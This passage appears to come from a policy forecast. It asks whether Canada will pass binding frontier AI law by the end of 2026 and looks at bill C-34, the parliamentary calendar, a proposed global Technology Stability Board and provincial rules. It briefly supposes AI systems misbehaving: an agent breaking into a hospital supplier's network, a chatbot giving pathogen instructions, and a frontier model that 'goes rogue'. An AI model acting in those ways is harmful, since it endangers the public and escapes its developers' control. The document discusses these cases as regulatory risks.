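| An agent built on Model A, with no public chatbot, breaks into a hospital supplier's network | No |

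The government's description of the bill supports this narrower reading. When it introduced the bill, the Government of Canada (2026) stressed basic protections for children online. The law firm Blakes says in *Canada's Digital Safety Act* that the bill covers the same seven categories of harmful content as its predecessor, the online harms bill C-63. In the blog post *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, arcanistzed called the chatbot provisions too narrow, too vague and not grounded enough in how companies build AI systems.

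The case against counting C-34 as frontier AI regulation is stronger. User numbers can reasonably supplement a capability test, as in Japan's proposed amendment, but C-34 has no test that separates a frontier model from an ordinary one. Its terrorism clause is also narrow. It would not cover a chatbot giving pathogen instructions to an extortionist with no political, religious or ideological motive, unless the chatbot also encouraged the violence. C-34 is better described as a consumer safety law that frontier companies would have to obey because they sell popular chatbots, so it would fail the target test even if it were already in force.

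### Could C-34 become law in 2026?

On 29 October, C-34 passed second reading, the Commons' vote on its general principles, according to *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech* from the right-wing outlet Rebel News. The heritage committee held hearings on 17 and 19 November and heard from Miller on 1 December. The media policy blogger howardalaw (2026) wrote on 5 December, in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year.

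After that, the bill still needs a report stage and third reading in the Commons, three readings in the Senate and royal assent. The Commons normally breaks for Christmas in mid-December, which would leave it roughly five to ten sitting days after 4 December. Parliament can move faster when everyone agrees. In 2021, it passed a ban on conversion therapy in nine days because the Commons skipped the usual stages by unanimous consent.

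No such agreement exists on C-34. Conservative MPs object that its definition of hateful content is broader than the one in criminal law and could lead to censorship, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. The government has a majority and can pass the bill without them, but probably not in two weeks. Miller said he was open to "reasonable" amendments and raised one himself, which would extend the bill to video game platforms (Collins, 2026, *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms*). Neither that change nor a narrower definition of hateful content would make C-34 a frontier AI law.

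Even after royal assent, the bill's duties would start only on a day or days chosen by the cabinet. The cabinet must also set a minimum number of users before any chatbot is regulated. The government then has to appoint the commissioners and hire their staff. The budget proposed $176.3 million over five years for a regulator that would oversee both C-34 and a separate privacy bill, C-36. C-34 would not qualify by 31 December, even if any enacted law about AI products counted, unless Parliament abandoned its timetable.

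### What the government says about frontier risk

Solomon has acknowledged that C-34 and similar laws don't settle the problem. At a press conference in Vancouver on 10 November, he argued that Canada already regulates some AI, because a company can't release an AI medical device without approval. He described a separate "real concern" that a frontier model "goes rogue" and does something its developers did not expect.

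Domestically, he cited the privacy legislation, the digital regulator and the Safety Institute. The first two mainly protect users and their data, and the institute can't compel anyone. He also pointed to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's research, which is trying to build AI that cannot go rogue. According to Gowling WLG, the joint investment in Bengio's Montréal organisation, LawZero, is $150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. This research might eventually make models safer, but it doesn't require other developers to change theirs.

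Neither the budget nor Solomon's reported statements since September promised a bill on frontier models. In late September, he said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*). Without a bill, the chance that Canada meets the main rule on 31 December is below 0.1%.

The government also has a financial interest in the industry. It agreed to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, which BetaKit's *AI Minister Evan Solomon on why Canadians won’t know the terms* describes as a frontier AI developer. As a shareholder, the government could press Cohere to be careful, but it would also lose money if regulation made the company less competitive, which could make ministers more reluctant to write strict rules. A high compute threshold, though, might exempt Cohere and apply mainly to its larger American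 rivals.

Canada's main proposal on frontier risk is a global Technology Stability Board, backed by Carney and Solomon, through which countries would cooperate on testing models, releasing them and reporting incidents. In the budget, the government said only that it would explore setting up such a body. On 3 December, days after the government disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its own systems, Solomon said the need had become "more urgent". Global News (2026) reports that he did not directly answer when asked whether the board would definitely be created.

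The model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. It monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations, but its charter creates no legal obligations. Its recommendations can still lead to binding rules. In 2015, for example, it agreed on a standard for how much loss the largest banks should be able to absorb, and national authorities then wrote the standard into their own rules.

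That worked because countries already had bank regulators with legal powers. If a technology board recommended that developers report every theft of model weights within 72 hours, no Canadian authority could currently make Model A's developer comply. Canada would first have to pass a statute much like the frontier AI law it now lacks. The board could help countries agree on what such laws should require, and smaller countries might find it easier to regulate American developers together, but Canada would still need its own binding law to count as one of the four G7 countries.

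### Provincial law

Canadian provinces can regulate some parts of the AI industry, and Solomon said in September that provincial regulators could write data-centre rules with "more legislative teeth" than the federal government's voluntary framework. Under the AI strategy Ontario announced on 30 November, the province wants to charge data centres larger than one megawatt its highest industrial electricity rate, according to CityNews' *Ontario unveils AI strategy, new rules for data centres* (2026). This could make it more expensive to train Model A in Ontario, but it would not require the developer to test the model.

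Other provincial rules concern particular uses of AI. Québec's privacy law requires companies to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated, and since January 2026 many Ontario employers have had to say in job advertisements if they use AI to screen applicants. As of 4 December 2026, no province was known to have imposed safety duties on frontier developers. Such a law would not count under the main rule, for the same reason that California's SB 53 does not.
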